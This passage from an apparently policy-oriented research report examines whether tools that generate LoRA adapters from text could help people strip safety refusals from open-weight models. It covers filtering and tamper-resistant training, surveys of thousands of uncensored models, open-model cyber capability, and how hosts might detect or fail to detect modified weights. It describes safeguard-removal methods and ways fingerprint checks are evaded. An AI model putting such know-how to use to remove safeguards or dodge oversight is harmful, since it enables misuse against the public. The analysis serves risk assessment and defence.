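Other experiments have found that filtered models relearn much faster. Casper and colleagues had suggested that tamper-resistant training might work better during pretraining than after it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried this in *DETER*, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the data and, once every 50 steps of pretraining, used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how many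 tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20.4 |

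The advantage of suppression grew with model size, even though Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler version on the largest model. Suppression reduced general ability only slightly. An unlearning method applied after pretraining was barely better than filtering alone at any size.

Two million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining text. The filtered model without suppression needed only 100,000 tokens, whereas the models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood 300 million. Much of this difference probably comes from what was measured. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its vocabulary and style, which takes few examples. O'Brien and colleagues instead tested whether their models could answer questions, which requires knowing the facts. A figure for how much fine-tuning a filtered model can withstand is therefore hard to interpret without knowing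 which test was used.

Filtering can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a 1.8-billion-parameter model that had undergone unlearning relearned medical text with 13 times fewer tokens than a model pretrained without the medical tokens, and 1.5 times fewer than one pretrained without the medical documents. But larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to the computation spent on pretraining them. Nobody has published a comparable test on a model close to the size of the leading open-weight ones, so how well filtering would protect them is uncertain.

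*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, names the compute required as the main limitation of filtering. This is compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' report that the filter itself takes little compute. A developer who filters before pretraining needs little extra compute, but one who wants to filter the data of a finished model has to repeat the pretraining. Whether filtering works also depends on the details of the filter. Casper and colleagues mention an evaluation of gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective.

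### What filtering leaves exposed

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for scientific knowledge than for general tendencies because precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without knowing any particular facts. If they are right, filtering can limit what people gain by removing a model's refusals, but it can't make those refusals harder to remove. It would do little against harms that require no specialist knowledge, such as harassment or imitating a particular person's writing.

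O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models use knowledge supplied in the prompt by writing 1,000 questions about biology papers and including the relevant abstract with each. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all answered well. Circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations when it processes material on a forbidden topic, largely prevented this. But none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with passages in the prompt.

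If circuit breaking stops a model from using a document in its prompt, an adapter that Doc-to-LoRA generates from that document should also be of little use, because the generator is trained to imitate the prompted model.

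## Released models, shared adapters and misuse in practice

Tamper-resistant training has not yet made refusals hard to remove, and public records show that many people have removed them. Those records also give some idea of whether a weight generator would have helped these people.

### Generators available to download

Sakana AI has published code and trained versions of both its generators, Text-to-LoRA and the later Doc-to-LoRA, so users do not have to do the meta-training themselves. SourcePulse has download instructions for Text-to-LoRA, and Sakana AI's code page, *Doc-to-LoRA (D2L)* (2026), has them for Doc-to-LoRA.

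| | Text-to-LoRA | Doc-to-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Task description | Document |
| Code page created | May 2025 | February 2026 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | MIT |
| Base models tested | Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B |
| Copies made by other developers | 53 by August 2025 | 89 by May 2026 |

Both licences allow almost any use, including commercial use, and neither lists forbidden purposes. The Text-to-LoRA demonstration needs a graphics card with more than 16 gigabytes of memory, which some home computers have. Charakorn and colleagues describe its chat interface as a proof of concept.

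Neither generator learned to remove refusals during training. The Decoder reports that Text-to-LoRA is sensitive to the wording of a description and does worse than ordinary adapters on complex tasks unlike those it was trained on.

### No documented cases

No published account of misuse appears to involve a weight generator. This is weak evidence that nobody has misused one, because the available surveys would probably have missed any such misuse.

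One of the most detailed surveys is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by the AI security company 10a Labs. It covers 3,471 models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. The methods it lists for removing safeguards include fine-tuning, LoRA adapters, direct edits to the weights and merging one model with another. Weight generators are not on the list, but 21% of the models came with no indication of the method, and the survey might have counted a generated adapter as an ordinary LoRA adapter. The results could therefore look the same even if generators had produced 1% of the models, or about 35.

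The 10a Labs survey ended less than a month after Doc-to-LoRA came out and about nine months after Text-to-LoRA. It did not cover private collections or most other hosting sites, where someone with criminal aims might prefer to keep a modified model.

Misuse of models modified in other ways is well documented. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite language models fine-tuned for malicious tasks.

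### Modified models in circulation

10a Labs counted 3,471 original models, meaning models that someone had published after deliberately removing the safeguards. At least 1,055 accounts had published one. Other people had made 8,164 repackaged copies, about 2.4 per original, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. These counts are approximate because a language model sorted the search results and nobody checked its classifications against human judgement.

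*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 modified models on the same site by September 2025. The search terms included "roleplay", so some of these models may still refuse harmful requests. The models had at least 43.1 million downloads in total, compared with 38.4 million for one popular unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The number of people who downloaded them is unknown but smaller, since one person or server can download the same model many times. 10a Labs reports that a third study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), identified about 11,000 such models by mapping the links between them.

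Sokhansanj tested whether the modifications worked by giving 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as those with 70 billion. Another language model, GPT-5, judged the answers. On a sample of 300, it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7% of the time about whether the model had complied.

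Someone who just wants a model that answers harmful requests can therefore choose from thousands that already exist, and a weight generator adds almost nothing for that purpose.

The download figures suggest that a few general-purpose models satisfy most users. The 20 most popular accounts supplied 85.8% of the downloads that Sokhansanj tracked. 10a Labs also found 1,643 public applications that use or recommend models without safeguards. One family of models powers 30% of these applications, and general chatbots are the largest category, at 37%. Generators might matter more if people wanted many different harmful changes.

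This evidence is limited because people can only download what somebody has made, so the figures would not reflect demand for changes that nobody offers. 10a Labs also attributes the leading family's popularity mainly to how easy it is to install. Demand may be more varied for image models, since a deepfake has to resemble a particular person, but Sokhansanj left image models out.

10a Labs classified 411 of the applications, about a quarter, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The rest could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. The classification is based on what the software is for, so it does not measure how much harm anyone has done with it.

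### When removal became easier

In theory, the main advantage of a weight generator is that it requires little skill. A free program that people began using in November 2025 gives a rough idea of what happens when less skill is needed. It automated the removal of a model's safeguards, which, according to 10a Labs, had previously required a working knowledge of the model's internal structure.

People published about 89 new modified models a month before the program appeared, and an average of about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055, and models made with the program accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. A novice can therefore already remove refusals without a generator or the expense of meta-training one.

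The nearly fourfold rise in supply had no obvious effect on use. New applications increased from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025, but growth began to accelerate months before the program came out. 10a Labs links this growth to other software that made models easier to install and run. If so, the difficulty of removing safeguards was not holding application developers back, and making removal even easier would probably change little.

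The comparison is crude because the data end only a few months after the program's release, and new applications take time to build. The data also cover only public projects, and a serious criminal has good reason to keep the software private.

### The capability of open-weight models

How dangerous a modified model is depends on what it can do, and open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

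A gap measured this way grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true gap larger. In May 2026, *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, put the average gap since January at four months.

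The gap in cybersecurity appears to be somewhat larger. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had estimated a similar gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

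AISI used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks for that estimate. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, got as far as a closed model released less than seven months before it. But the simulated networks have no active defenders, so these results may overstate what the models could do against a well-protected organisation. AISI's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June 2026 on three new simulations with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest one.

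Even with a stable gap, open-weight models keep becoming more capable, including small ones. According to Epoch AI, models that fit on a home graphics card have matched the best models of any size within about a year. This matters for weight generators because most of them work only with small base models.

Some of the most capable open-weight models have hardly any refusals to remove. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, and they contrast the result with Anthropic's own models, so they have an interest in the finding. But safeguards also rarely hindered AISI when it tested other open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked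 again.

A weight generator would add almost nothing to the risk from a model that already complies with most dangerous requests. The safety gap that Dombrowski and colleagues measured is small for any such model, however much it knows, so the risk can be high even when the gap is small.

### Access to help and the ability to do harm

A person may get a full answer to a harmful question and still be unable to act on it. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly change whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

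Laboratory work depends on manual skill, equipment and practice, which a written answer does not supply. If a model's full help makes little difference to what people achieve, removing its refusals can't make much difference either. Measures such as the safety gap, which multiply a model's knowledge by its willingness to answer, don't account for whether the answers help people do the work.

AI help may still be useful to novices, because a trial of 153 people could have missed a small but real difference, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. The trial also tested whether having AI help mattered, not whether a model's refusals matter. People with laboratory training might benefit more than novices, or might need less help.

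The result is even less informative about cyberattacks, because an unsafe model can do much of the work itself and so lead to harm more directly than in biology. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

### Deciding what to release

Developers can most easily control access to a model before they publish its weights. A weight generator does not weaken this control, because its adapters are useless to someone who cannot change the base model.

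Casper and colleagues describe staged release, in which a developer first gives access to a small group, or offers the model only through its own servers, and watches for unexpected uses. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October 2026 and published the weights in November. A few weeks of use may be enough to discover some problems, but the company can't fix problems in copies that people have already downloaded.

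Developers could also keep some of a model's layers on their own servers while users run the rest. A generator could then adapt only the layers that the user holds. But this slows the model, and Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can reconstruct small hidden portions of a model.

Delay also gives other people time to prepare. Anthropic initially limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. AISI likewise treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Weight generators do not shorten that time, because it depends on when capable weights become public, not on whether there is a way to modify them.

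Restricting the release of model weights means losing some real benefits. An organisation can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it and rely on it without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it. It can also save money. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for the closed Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. Researchers need access to weights for many kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own. Casper and colleagues add that open models keep power over the technology from concentrating in a few companies.

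Sirisha Rambhatla, director of the University of Waterloo's Critical Machine Learning Lab, calls open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability" in the university's announcement of the tests in which all 21 such models proved modifiable. For example, research on weight generators and on defences against them depends on base models whose weights are public. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the capabilities of GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

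The case for open release is therefore strongest for models that would not be very dangerous without refusals. A developer can test for this before release by removing the refusals itself and measuring what the model can then do. Casper and colleagues recommend testing under fine-tuning and other kinds of tampering, though few developers report doing so.

The test stays useful when new ways of removing safety fine-tuning appear, because the developer already assumes that someone will succeed. A generator would change the result only if its adapters made the model more capable than other methods could, for instance by adding information from specialist documents. The developer can also check for that by putting the same documents in the prompt.

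### What a host can take down

Casper and colleagues report that hosting sites struggle to identify models that break their content rules. Removing a model achieves little once other people have copied it. Hugging Face removed an account that had published 936 repackaged models, but 10a Labs found that copies remained available elsewhere.

Copying is more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies, so rules for a few large distributors would affect much of the supply. A good generator could weaken this approach, because anyone with it and the original base model could produce an unsafe version without a distributor.

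A generator would also undermine any system that recognises known files, such as a host's list of digital fingerprints for banned adapters. Changing one number in an adapter changes its fingerprint, and a generator can produce a new adapter from a reworded description in under a second. Two people with the same generator could share the description instead of the adapter and each generate it themselves. But repackaging a model also changes its fingerprint, so the 8,164 repackaged copies would already defeat exact matching.

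Comparing the weights themselves would be harder to evade. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights. If a host has the original model, it can subtract the original weights from those of an uploaded version:

W′ − W = (α/r)BA

Merging a rank-8 adapter makes a change of rank at most 8 to each weight matrix, whereas full fine-tuning normally makes a change of much higher rank. Unless rounding errors from compression hid this pattern, the host could therefore tell that someone had merged an adapter, but not what the adapter did.

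Yang and colleagues found that adapters from the same generator point in similar directions, even when they are generated from different documents. A host might use this to recognise a generator's output, but its harmful and harmless adapters would look much the same, and blocking them all would mainly affect honest users.

Testing how a model behaves is more reliable. In early 2026, people uploaded up to 1,077 modified models a month. Giving each one the 1,840 harmful requests that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used would produce about two million answers a month, which a large host could probably handle. But 10a Labs found these models largely through their names and descriptions, so a host that also wanted to catch unlabelled ones would have to test every model on its site. Hugging Face had more than two million models in September 2025, and testing them all would produce over 3.7 billion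 answers.

Behavioural tests work equally well on uploaded adapters, both generated and ordinary, but they can't detect adapters that people generate on their own computers and never share.

### Companies that run or fine-tune models

Some companies fine-tune models for customers and can screen the training data that customers upload. Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful data as an unsolved problem. Someone using a generator could avoid this screening if the company let customers upload finished adapters, because there would be no training data to inspect. The company could test the adapted model before making it available, which would also catch the effects of harmful training data that its filters had missed.

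Screening might become easier if the company ran the generator itself, because it would have one description or document to read instead of thousands of examples. However, an innocent text could still produce an adapter that accidentally weakened refusals.

Companies that run models for the public seem to offer few without safeguards. When Sokhansanj checked one large service in October 2025, only one of its 529 models lacked them. Most people who want such a model therefore run it on their own computers or rented machines, where nobody screens their adapters.

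### Licences and law

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads, finds that licences with acceptable-use policies are replacing those that allow any use. Such a licence gives a developer grounds to object to misuse, but the developer has to find out about it first, and an adapter that a user generates, applies and deletes leaves no public trace.

The same study found that fine-tuned versions of other models account for 21% of downloads. Most of them have nothing to do with removing safeguards, so a general restriction on modifying models would also block a lot of unrelated work.

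Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the EU AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Removing refusals by ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than that, as does a single pass through a generator. According to Sokhansanj, China instead regulates access to models without safeguards on ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site. A rule about access to finished models would not cover a privately generated adapter unless the rule also applied to the generator.
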